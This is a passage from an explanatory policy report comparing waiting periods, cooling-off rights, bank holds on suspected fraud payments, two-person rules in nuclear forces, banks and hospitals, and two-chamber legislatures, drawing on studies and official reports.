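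Myers used difference-in-differences on state data from 1992 onwards. One-trip laws caused modest delays but no substantial lasting fall in abortions. Two-trip laws reduced the abortion rate among a state's residents by 8.9% and increased births by 1.5%. Births would have risen by about 1.9% if every prevented abortion had led to one, so roughly three-quarters seem to have done so. Two-trip laws also increased the share of abortions in the second trimester by 19%, which would raise the average share from 11.6% to about 13.9%.

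Counselling in person might change more minds than counselling by phone, which could explain some of the difference. Myers therefore looked at how far women had to travel. Under two-trip laws, births to women under 30 rose by 2.3% in the quarter of counties closest to a provider and by 7.8% in the quarter furthest away. Distance should not make counselling three times as persuasive, so this is good evidence that the trip itself stopped some women from getting abortions. Births to this group also rose more in the poorest counties (4.5%) than in the least poor (1.6%). That fits the same explanation, but women in poorer counties may differ in other ways.

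Tennessee's law, which took effect in 2015, required an in-person consultation with a doctor at least 48 hours before an abortion. In *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2019) compared Tennessee with states that made no similar change. They estimate that the law increased the second-trimester share of abortions by 48% to 73%. No comparison state had such a large relative increase. Their results also suggest that the total number of abortions fell, but a single state provides too little data to be sure. Lindo had earlier served as an expert witness in litigation over the law.

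A 48-hour rule can delay an abortion by weeks if a woman has to arrange more time off work and the clinic has few appointments. Lindo and Pineda-Torres estimate that the extra consultation cost women up to $256 in fees, travel, lost wages and childcare, or up to $929 in total if the delay meant they needed a different procedure or clinic. Medical risks also increase later in pregnancy, so for women who went ahead anyway, the law made the abortion more expensive and often more dangerous without changing their decision.

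Surveys suggest that few women change their minds during the wait. Myers cites evidence that about 90% are confident of their decision when they first contact a provider. A study in Utah followed 500 women who had counselling in person and then faced a 72-hour wait. Fewer than 5% said that the visit and the wait had made them less certain, and most of those had felt conflicted from the start. A woman can become less certain and still have an abortion, so changes of mind probably explain only a small part of the 8.9% fall. But people may not report their doubts accurately, and surveys at clinics leave out women who never reached one.

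Some supporters also want fewer abortions, whatever causes the decline. When South Dakota adopted a 72-hour wait, its governor spoke of reducing abortion by encouraging women to consider alternatives. A legislator who believes abortion is wrong may welcome a decline caused by travel costs, but such a decline is not evidence that women decided more carefully.

### Cancelling a purchase

A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in 1974 gives Americans three days to cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers. Its supporters argued that people at home cannot walk away from a salesman as they could in a shop, or compare prices while he is there. European Union law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most purchases made online, by phone or at the door, without giving a reason. For goods, the period normally starts on delivery.

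Few American buyers seem to use their right to cancel. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern 2014), research assistants called 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, 35% said nobody ever cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported a rate of 10% or more. These are sellers' recollections, and the most aggressive sellers may have been the least willing to talk. But a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission, found nobody who had used the right.

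Low use of the cancellation right may mean that most buyers are satisfied. Only seven people in the 1981 survey were unhappy before the product arrived. However, about 82% of buyers received the product after the three days had passed, so most could not have discovered a defect in time to cancel. The European rule avoids this problem for goods by starting the cancellation period on delivery.

Among buyers who do have regrets, there are several reasons not to cancel:

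- **Ignorance of the right.** In Sovern's survey, 53% of the sellers who relied on written notice alone said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. Nobody assigned sellers to these groups at random, so franker sellers may differ in other ways. Ignorance is also only part of the story, since 43% of the consumers in the 1981 survey mentioned the three-day right without prompting.
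- **Attachment.** People tend to value things more once they own them. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten in each group refused to swap. Sovern suggests that a buyer may feel this way about a product that has not even arrived.
- **Inertia.** A buyer who does nothing keeps the contract. O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of procrastination predicts that some people will plan to cancel tomorrow until the right expires. Others may not want to admit a mistake or offend the seller.

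An Australian study tested this reluctance more directly. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people given a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when the alternative was better by their own standards. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern raised the possibility that a right to cancel could protect even buyers who never use it, by leading sellers to treat them better. But a dishonest seller who loses fewer than 1% of sales to cancellations has little reason to change. The right can even help that seller, who can tell a hesitant customer to sign now and cancel later. Honest sellers may not need the rule. In another 1981 survey, 81% of the executives who knew their company's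 practice before 1974 said that it had let customers cancel. The rule does at least seem cheap, since more than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about cost said that the right had cost them little or nothing.

### Confirming beforehand or cancelling afterwards

In 1968 the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose the terms of a loan three days before taking the borrower's home as security. House and Senate negotiators changed this to a three-day right to cancel after signing, and their report did not explain why. Borrowers therefore have to act to cancel the loan, whereas under the House version they would have had to act after reading the terms to get it.

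Suppose 100 people ask for something, and 10 of them no longer want it a few days later. Suppose also that whenever the rule requires a further step, one person in five fails to take it because it is expensive, inconvenient or easy to forget.

| What the rule requires | Want it and get it | Want it but do not get it | Regret it but are stuck with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to confirm | 72 | 18 | 0 |
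| Cancel if you regret it | 90 | 0 | 2 |

Requiring confirmation reduces the number of people who go ahead by 28, while a right to cancel reduces it by only 8. Confirmation prevents 10 mistakes instead of 8, and the other 18 people it stops still wanted what they had asked for. A legislator who looked only at the totals might therefore think it prevents more than three times as many mistakes as it does under a right to cancel. The gap in prevented mistakes is larger if people with regrets are much less likely to cancel than this, as the consumer evidence suggests. If four in five fail to act, a right to cancel would help only 2 of the 10.

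A right to cancel is useless for an irreversible act such as an abortion. For purchases, it lets buyers examine the goods before deciding whether to keep them, and it doesn't delay those who are satisfied. It works best when the cancellation period starts on delivery and cancelling takes almost no effort. A rule that makes people confirm their decision suits a purchase that sellers push hard and buyers can easily postpone, because the salesman's pressure alone no longer secures the sale. Such a rule is a poor choice when the second step is expensive or the act becomes riskier with time, as with a second trip to a distant abortion clinic.

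A legislature can also keep the wait and remove the second step. A Chinese divorce could take effect automatically after 30 days unless a spouse withdrew the application. Couples would have the same time to reconsider, and nobody would stay married because of a missed appointment. An abusive spouse could still withdraw the application, so victims of violence would need an exemption or a quick court procedure.

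## Bank powers to delay suspicious payments

A right to cancel is little use to someone who has sent money to a fraudster by instant transfer, because the fraudster can move the money on within minutes. In authorised push-payment fraud, the fraudster tricks the victim into sending the payment, sometimes by using AI to impersonate someone. Passwords and security codes don't prevent this, because the real customer is giving the bank the instruction.

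Some victims mean to pay a real person, such as the solicitor handling their house purchase, but a fraudster has given them the wrong account details. Others pay the person they intended to, for goods or an investment that doesn't exist. UK banks check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the account. This can expose a fraudster posing as a solicitor, but it does not help a customer who trusts the seller of a fake investment.

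Banks usually recover little of the money that customers send to scammers. *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, found that victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund.

### Up to four business days

In October 2024, the UK government amended *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) to give banks more time to investigate suspicious payments. Normally, the customer's bank must get the money to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day after receiving the order. Before the amendment, this limit also applied to payments that a bank was still investigating.

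Suppose a bank receives an order on a Thursday, in a week without public holidays. It would normally have to complete the payment by the end of Friday. To hold it longer, the bank must do the following:

1. By the end of Friday, it must have reasonable grounds to suspect that the order results from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer.
2. It must need the extra time to contact the customer or a relevant third party, such as the police or the recipient's bank.
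3. By the end of Friday, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the customer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful.
4. It must decide as soon as it has the answers it needs, and by the end of the following Wednesday at the latest. That is the fourth business day after it received the order.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks' conduct, explains the test in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). Reasonable grounds must have a basis in fact and go beyond speculation, but the bank doesn't have to know that there is a fraud. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions, but it isn't enough on its own to justify suspicion.

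The hold gives the bank time to gather information, and the bank must release the payment once it has established that the payment should go through. The customer does not have to wait out a fixed period, as a gun buyer in Colorado does. The FCA also accepts that a bank may use the time to talk the customer out of paying. Some firms had asked for this because a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank.

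During the hold, the money stays in the customer's account and earns any interest due, but the customer cannot spend it. The bank must cover interest and charges that the delay directly causes, such as a late fee on a credit card. It does not have to compensate for wider losses, such as a missed investment.

### Why a bank would use the power

Banks may delay suspicious payments but don't have to. They have had a stronger reason to do so since 7 October 2024, about three weeks before the new power took effect, when the Payment Systems Regulator began requiring them to refund most victims of this kind of fraud. The victim's bank must usually pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money bears half the cost. Banks may deduct up to £100 and may refuse claims from customers who were not careful enough, but neither exception applies to people whose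 vulnerability made it harder to protect themselves. The duty does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Suppose a £10,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and calling the customer would stop half of such frauds. On average, the call prevents a loss of 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = £500. Before the duty, a bank that never refunded victims saved nothing by calling. Now it saves half of the £500, so the call is worthwhile if it costs the bank less than £250. A bank that already refunded every victim in full now saves less from the call, but it has a new reason to look for stolen money arriving in its customers' accounts.

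Interviews support this explanation. One firm told Frontier Economics that the refund duty was "the main driver behind the investment" in a programme that included holding higher-risk payments. Firms that had rarely refunded victims were more likely to report major new controls than those that had followed an earlier voluntary refund code. Firms also added controls because they wanted to protect customers and keep their trust.

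The duty may also lead banks to hold too many payments, because a bank shares the cost of a fraud it misses, while the customer bears most of the harm when it delays a legitimate payment.

### Losses before and after

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, publishes annual totals that include each case in the year a bank confirms or closes it. The table uses its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026); the figures for other scams are calculated by subtraction.

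| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 232,427 | 231,474 | 248,070 |
| Total losses | £459.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m |
| Losses to investment scams | £107.8m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
| Losses to other scams | £351.9m | £325.9m | £354.9m |
| Money returned to victims | £287.3m | £271.7m | £354.3m |

Losses rose by 19% in the first full year of the new rules. But victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the cases in the 2025 figures began before October 2024.

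Frontier Economics instead counted scams by the date of the payment and included only those that victims reported within six months. On that basis, losses in the year after October 2024 were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. This method avoids the reporting delay, but it leaves out most of the scams that take longest to come to light, so it cannot show whether investment fraud fell.

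Late reports of investment scams account for only part of the difference between the two sets of figures. According to UK Finance, losses to all other scams were about the same in 2025 as in 2023. The remaining difference is partly because UK Finance includes larger businesses and payments abroad, which the evaluation excludes. Victims of some other scams, especially romance scams, also take a long time to report them.

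Early totals can also change. *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025), by the consumer group Which?, reported a 20% fall in cases for 2024. UK Finance has since revised its data, reducing the fall to less than 0.5%.

Victims got back 65% of all the losses that Frontier Economics examined, up from 54% before the duty. The PSR (2026) gives a higher figure, 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, because it counts only qualifying claims. There is little sign that the promise of a refund has made customers careless, perhaps because only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025.

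### What caused the fall?

Even if the 21% fall is real, the power to delay payments may have contributed little to it. Around the same time, banks began refunding more victims, strengthening their warnings and holding more payments. More banks also began checking recipients' names in October 2024. Like China's divorce rule, the refund duty took effect everywhere at once, so researchers have no comparison group and cannot easily separate the effects of refunds, warnings and delays. The evaluation's terms of reference did not include the delay power.

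Frontier Economics' best evidence that the refund duty reduced fraud is that fraud fell most at the banks where it had been most common. The five banks with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. This is consistent with the change in incentives, but banks with unusually high fraud in the nine months before the policy might have improved anyway. Frontier Economics concludes that the duty was at least partly responsible for the fall, but the PSR attributes the whole £73 million to it in its announcement.

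The government expected the delay power to have a modest effect. The Treasury's best estimate was that it would save banks about £9 million a year in refunds, at 2019 prices. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews official cost estimates, examined this forecast in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). If the forecast was right, delays explain only a small part of a £73 million fall.

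Some fraud may also have moved to payments abroad, which the refund duty does not cover. Consumers' losses on these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that the refund policies cost banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. If the duty caused all of this rise, and scams that victims are slow to report fell as much as others, the policies' net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics thinks the true result is probably better, because fraud would otherwise have grown. These figures exclude the distress that victims avoided and the harm to honest customers whose payments banks delayed.

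### Nobody has published a count

Neither UK Finance nor the regulators' reports on refunds give the number of payments banks have held under the new power. The FCA expects banks to record their reasons for each delay, how long it lasted and whether the payment went ahead. It planned to collect data through ordinary supervision first and consult on permanent reporting later. The RPC had rated the government's plan for monitoring the law as weak.

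When Frontier Economics asked about payment friction for its technical report, banks said they were asking more questions and freezing more payments, but they still gave no comparable figures on how often they held payments or how many of those payments were genuine. One bank said it had held more payments at first, then resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether the power to delay payments is stopping many frauds or mostly inconveniencing customers.

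False alarms are probably most common among large payments to new recipients. House deposits fit this description, which is also why fraudsters want to intercept them. If a buyer sends a deposit on Thursday to complete a purchase on Friday, a hold until Wednesday could disrupt a chain of sales. One firm also warned that holds could affect businesses that need to pay their staff. Businesses above a certain size can agree with their bank to opt out of the delay rules, but house buyers cannot. The service that handles complaints against banks has received relatively few about delays, though many people may not complain about a late payment.

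### Customers who insist

A hold helps only if the bank discovers the fraud or persuades the customer that the payment is a scam. Fraudsters can prepare for this by telling victims to expect a call from the bank and giving them a false story to repeat. Banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff sometimes have to speak to customers directly to break the fraudster's "spell".

Under one scheme, staff in bank branches can also call the police, who may arrive while the customer is still there. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and came back to withdraw another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. A member of staff raised the alarm, and police arrested the two men in the van. The scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and, by UK Finance's count, prevented £58.8 million in losses. That total assumes the customers would otherwise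 have lost the money.

Singapore has a stronger measure for people who insist on paying. Since 1 July 2025, police who reasonably believe that someone will send money to a scammer have been able to order banks to restrict that person's accounts, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times. It blocks transfers, cash withdrawals and credit, but the person can ask the police to release money for bills and daily expenses. They can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police, although Rahmat Lim's *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025* notes that the order stays in force during the appeal.

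Police had issued only 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, two had expired after the maximum number of extensions, and police had lifted one because they thought the person was no longer at risk. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and police had approved their requests. The ministry did not say whether the two people whose orders expired later paid the scammers.

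Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, but so few orders are very unlikely to have caused the drop. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits other measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation scams.

A Singapore order intrudes much more on the person affected than a British hold does. It can stop an adult from using their own money for months because the police predict that they will make a mistake. A British bank can delay a payment for only a few days, after which a customer who still wants to pay may be able to do so through that bank or another.

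### Delaying some payments or all of them

The UK and Singapore delay payments only when someone suspects fraud. A country could instead delay every payment, which would require no judgement about individual customers but would affect far more of them.

The Treasury expected about 0.12% of payments to raise a potential fraud alert, or 1,200 in every million. UK Finance's fraud count and the payment volume in the Treasury's forecast imply that roughly 80 in every million UK payments are fraudulent. If the alerts include half of these frauds, and banks hold every payment that raises an alert, they would delay 1,160 honest payments to catch 40 fraudulent ones, or 29 for each fraud. Delaying every payment would hold up about 12,500 honest payments for each fraudulent one. Banks can clear many alerts within minutes, so targeted delays may disrupt even fewer honest payments.

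A universal delay would also cover the 40 frauds that raise no alert. This matters because fraudsters often start with small, ordinary-looking payments. Romance scams involve almost ten payments each on average. But if nobody investigates during the delay, it helps only when the victim recognises the fraud before the payment is sent.

A delay is most likely to help when the fraud depends on panic, such as when a caller pretends to be from the bank and tells the customer to move their savings immediately. Losses to scammers posing as police or bank staff fell to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since at least 2020. Investment scams cost four times as much, and a four-day wait does little for a victim who will believe in the investment for another year.

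A rule that applies to every customer can be limited to certain kinds of payment. In 2021, after robbers had begun forcing people to send money from their phones, Brazil's central bank set a default limit of 1,000 reais on night-time transfers between individuals through Pix, the country's instant payment system. Customers could ask for a higher limit, but the increase took at least 24 hours to take effect, so a victim could not raise the limit on the spot.

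Banks could delay only the first large payment to a new recipient and start the wait when the customer registers the recipient's account. A house buyer could then register the solicitor's account a week early and pay on time, while someone being rushed by a fraudster would still have to wait.

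## Two-person rules in nuclear forces, banks and hospitals

A two-person rule bars anyone from performing a critical action alone, however sure they are that it is right. It doesn't depend on persuasion, whereas a bank that delays a suspicious payment often has to talk the customer out of it. Nuclear forces, banks and hospitals use such rules, but their records include cases in which two, three or four sets of people missed the same mistake.

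### Access to nuclear weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task and must understand its safety and security requirements.

The U.S. Air Force (2020) says its two-person rule for nuclear weapons is meant to limit and detect opportunities for a lone individual to do something wrong. Each team member must pass a reliability screening, complete training and be assigned to the task. Anyone who sees a wrong step must act immediately to stop it. Areas that contain weapons or critical components are "no-lone zones", and it is a violation if someone alone in one has had the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if they did nothing.

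Other provisions make it harder to satisfy the rule in name only. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and the person controlling entry to a no-lone zone cannot pair with someone inside it. During some maintenance work at missile launch sites, two combination locks secure a door, and no individual may know both combinations.

### Launching a missile

Two officers staff each underground control centre for the Minuteman III, the US land-based nuclear missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires both to authenticate an order before sending a launch command. It allows one of them to sleep on duty, but only while the container holding the authentication codes is locked. At an older site that the National Park Service describes, the two launch switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both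 keys at once.

A dishonest pair of officers would still need outside help to launch a missile. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, two officers turning their keys together send only one "launch vote", and a launch takes votes from two separate crews. Normally, at least two control centres must also be able to monitor each missile and cancel a launch command. If only one centre sends a command, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives the others time to notice and cancel it. The delay helps because other crews have a duty to act during it. It need not slow an authorised launch, since a genuine order should quickly produce a second vote.

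### One person decides

The launch crews check that an order is genuine. They don't judge whether using nuclear weapons is wise, and US law does not require anyone to agree with the president that it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's "sole authority" to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the president's order. Officers are required to obey only lawful orders, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

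The main argument for leaving the decision to one person is speed. Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from nearby submarines in perhaps half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Requiring a second person's consent could use up those minutes, or prevent retaliation if that person was dead or out of reach. This argument is much weaker when the United States is considering using nuclear weapons first and no attack is imminent. Members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict first use. Another bill would require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if Congress had not declared war.

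A president could decide alone to use nuclear weapons without violating either of two recent commitments about AI. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control.

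### The submarine B-59

A second officer may have prevented a nuclear attack during the Cuban missile crisis, though accounts conflict. On 27 October 1962, US ships were dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo. In the best-known version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior flotilla officer on board, refused to consent.

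The evidence that Arkhipov refused outright is thin. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, has translated a crew member's recollection in which Savitsky talks furiously of sinking the Americans, then controls his anger, consults Arkhipov and the political officer, and decides to surface. Peace News compares this with two other officers' accounts. All three agree that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo while the submarine was underwater and then changed his mind. According to Peace News, he needed both officers' consent to fire, and Arkhipov probably helped to change his mind.

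Ketov, who commanded another Soviet submarine, gave a different version in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive. In his telling, Savitsky was on the conning tower when he mistook American signals for an attack and called for an urgent dive and the torpedo. He couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling, called him back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. In his own account, which the National Security Archive also covers, Arkhipov recalled a searchlight blinding the men on the bridge but played down his role and how close Savitsky came to firing.

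Neither the crew member nor Ketov describes Arkhipov casting a veto. If Ketov is right, the blocked stairway caused a few moments' delay, during which Arkhipov corrected the captain's false belief. His seniority may have mattered as much as any formal power to refuse, because a junior officer might not have dared to call the captain back.

### Four missed checks

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, and nobody at either base knew they were on board. The bomber was meant to carry twelve cruise missiles without warheads, on two racks of six called pylons. Staff at Minot had decided to swap one of the scheduled pylons for another. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used in their daily work, so the crews collected the original pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads.

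The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) identifies four groups that should have checked what the missiles contained: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew. None did so properly. An officer in the aircrew inspected only the pylon without warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The missiles then sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the correct procedure and found the warheads.

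If each of the four groups had independently missed such an error one time in ten, all four would have missed it only once in 10,000 times. But the groups all believed the missiles were harmless, and shortcuts had become normal in their organisation. The storage crew's check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but the crews were already connecting the trailer to the tow vehicle during the check. Placards and orange cones had once marked missiles without warheads, but at Minot a single sheet of paper had replaced them. Investigators later found that some other crews did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant physically looking at it.

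The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, though it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing the signatures back. It also recommended storing nuclear weapons separately from missiles without warheads, which would make a mix-up less likely rather than add another chance to catch one. According to *Misplaced Nukes* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's investigator blamed a breakdown in training, discipline, supervision and leadership.

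Investigators can reconstruct a failure like this in detail, but they cannot count the people whom a two-person rule deterred from tampering. No US nuclear weapon has detonated by accident or without authority, but the armed forces also rely on codes, locks, seals and personnel screening. Nobody can tell how much the two-person rule contributed to that record without a similar force that lacks the rule for comparison. The Department of Defense promises only "acceptable assurance" from its combined safeguards.

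### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could increase the danger for three reasons. Guards may slacken when they rely on one another. One failure can defeat several safeguards together, as when a guard is secretly working with the attackers. An organisation that feels better protected may also take more risks.

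Guards are themselves a source of danger. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, one database attributes 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities to guards. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, the chance that a group of ten includes at least one is about 1 in 100. If sabotage takes two guards acting together, it requires at least two traitors among the ten, and the chance of that is about 1 in 22,000, provided that guards do not recruit each other. Hiring more guards therefore adds people who could cause harm, but a two-person rule limits what any one of them can do. The Department of Defense applies both ideas by requiring at least two people for an operation but no more than it needs.

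Bunn showed how much the argument about effort depends on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tried models in which each addition lowers it by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table shows the force's chance of success under each model, assuming the force succeeds if any one guard does.

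| Guards | Each loses 15 points per addition | Each loses 15% per addition | Each loses 5% per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the first version implausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces, which suggests that experienced managers don't see effectiveness collapse at six. He found no public data on how guards' effort changes. A larger force could make guards try harder, since some at US power plants said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of defeating. A larger force can also provide enough people for a two-person rule where a small one could not. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a security system in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three reasons, but a simulation cannot supply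 the missing data on guards' behaviour. Bunn proposed collecting those data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage, although guards who know they are in a test may be less likely to slacken.

### Three approvals for one mistaken payment

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also mistakenly repaid the whole loan with almost $900 million of its own money. According to the federal trial court's 2021 decision, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, one contractor entered the payment, another checked it and a Citibank manager gave the final approval.

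To keep the loan principal inside the bank, the staff had to enter an internal account in three fields. All three people believed that one field was enough. The manager saw a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not include the amount, and he was expecting the interest to leave. Unlike the pairs in the laboratory bribery experiments, the three had nothing to gain from the mistake. They shared a misunderstanding, and an extra signature does little to correct an error when the signers share it. A reviewer who knew nothing about the fields could have caught the mistake by comparing the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million due.

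Staff noticed the error the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. The trial court allowed them to keep it, and Citibank did not win on appeal until September 2022.

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business who wanted to sell $58 million of shares entered 58 million as the number of units, which created an order worth $444 billion. The trader didn't need anyone else's approval to place it. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 penalty notice, automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order and the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up window had listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling and could override them all at once. A required second approval would have given someone else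 a chance to question the amount.

A check at a different point in the process caught a later error. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported the following February. The employee who entered the payment and a second who checked it both missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught it about 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed it without losing any money. The third employee was looking at the payment's effect rather than the entry screen, where an unusual backup system had filled the amount field with zeros that the user was supposed to delete.

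The newspaper also saw an internal report that counted ten near misses of at least $1 billion at Citigroup in 2024, down from 13 in 2023. In each case, the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. The count leaves out wrong payments that a second approver stopped before they were processed, and judging the rule would require counting those too. Citigroup also had no similar group of payments with only one approver for comparison.

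### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals offer better evidence because researchers can watch nurses give medicines with and without a second check and compare the errors. Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies of the practice. Only three were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

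A check is independent if the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out a calculated dose and asking whether it looks right. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished the two kinds of check.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), whose team overlaps with Koyama's, made this distinction in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observations with patients' records to find errors. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

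| Check that nurses made when the hospital required two | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses almost always followed the double-check rule, but the second nurse almost never judged the dose separately. For doses covered by the rule, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower odds to 21% higher. The data also come mostly from primed checks, so they cannot show that independent checks fail.

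Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and did so for about a quarter. The odds of an error were significantly lower, by 29%, for the doses they double-checked. Nurses may check more attentively when they have asked for help because something worries them. But nurses who choose to double-check may also be more careful in general, or may do it when the ward is quiet and errors are less likely anyway.

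A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. A hospital could use those hours to double-check fewer drugs, with the second nurse calculating the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer. Westbrook's team saw too few checks of that kind to tell whether they would prevent more errors.

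## Two chambers, supermajorities and emergency laws

James Madison's *The Federalist 62* (1788), a newspaper essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, is a classic defence of requiring two chambers to pass every law. Madison argued that a single large assembly tends to yield to "sudden and violent passions" and follow factious leaders into harmful decisions. A smaller senate with longer terms could correct this. In *The Federalist 63*, he applied the argument to voters too. When the public demands something it will later regret, a senate can "suspend the blow" until reason returns.

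Madison admitted that a second chamber could sometimes do harm by blocking laws. He accepted the risk because he thought American legislatures made too many laws, and he treated their constant repeals and amendments as evidence of bad lawmaking. But a second chamber also makes repeal harder, so a fall in repeals could mean either that laws have improved or that bad ones have become harder to remove. He also noted that Sparta, Rome and Carthage, the only long-lived republics he knew of, all had senates, but three surviving cases are not enough to show that senates made them last.

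### When both chambers agree

In *Frictionless Government and Foreign Relations*, Deeks and Eichensehr (2024) examine what happens when both houses of Congress, both parties and the president all strongly support a policy. They call this "frictionless government" and find that it usually follows an attack or another foreign threat. In three of their cases, the policy did serious harm.

| Decision | Time taken | Votes | What happened later |
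|---|---|---|---|
| Internment of Japanese Americans, 1942 | President's order 74 days after Pearl Harbor; Congress added criminal penalties a month later, in 10 days | Voice votes, with no count | Congress apologised in 1988 |
| Gulf of Tonkin Resolution on Vietnam, 1964 | 2 days after the president's request | House 416–0, Senate 88–2 | Congress repealed it in 1971 |
| Authorization for Use of Military Force, 2001 | 3 days after the September 11 attacks | House 420–1, Senate 98–0 | Still in force in late 2024 |

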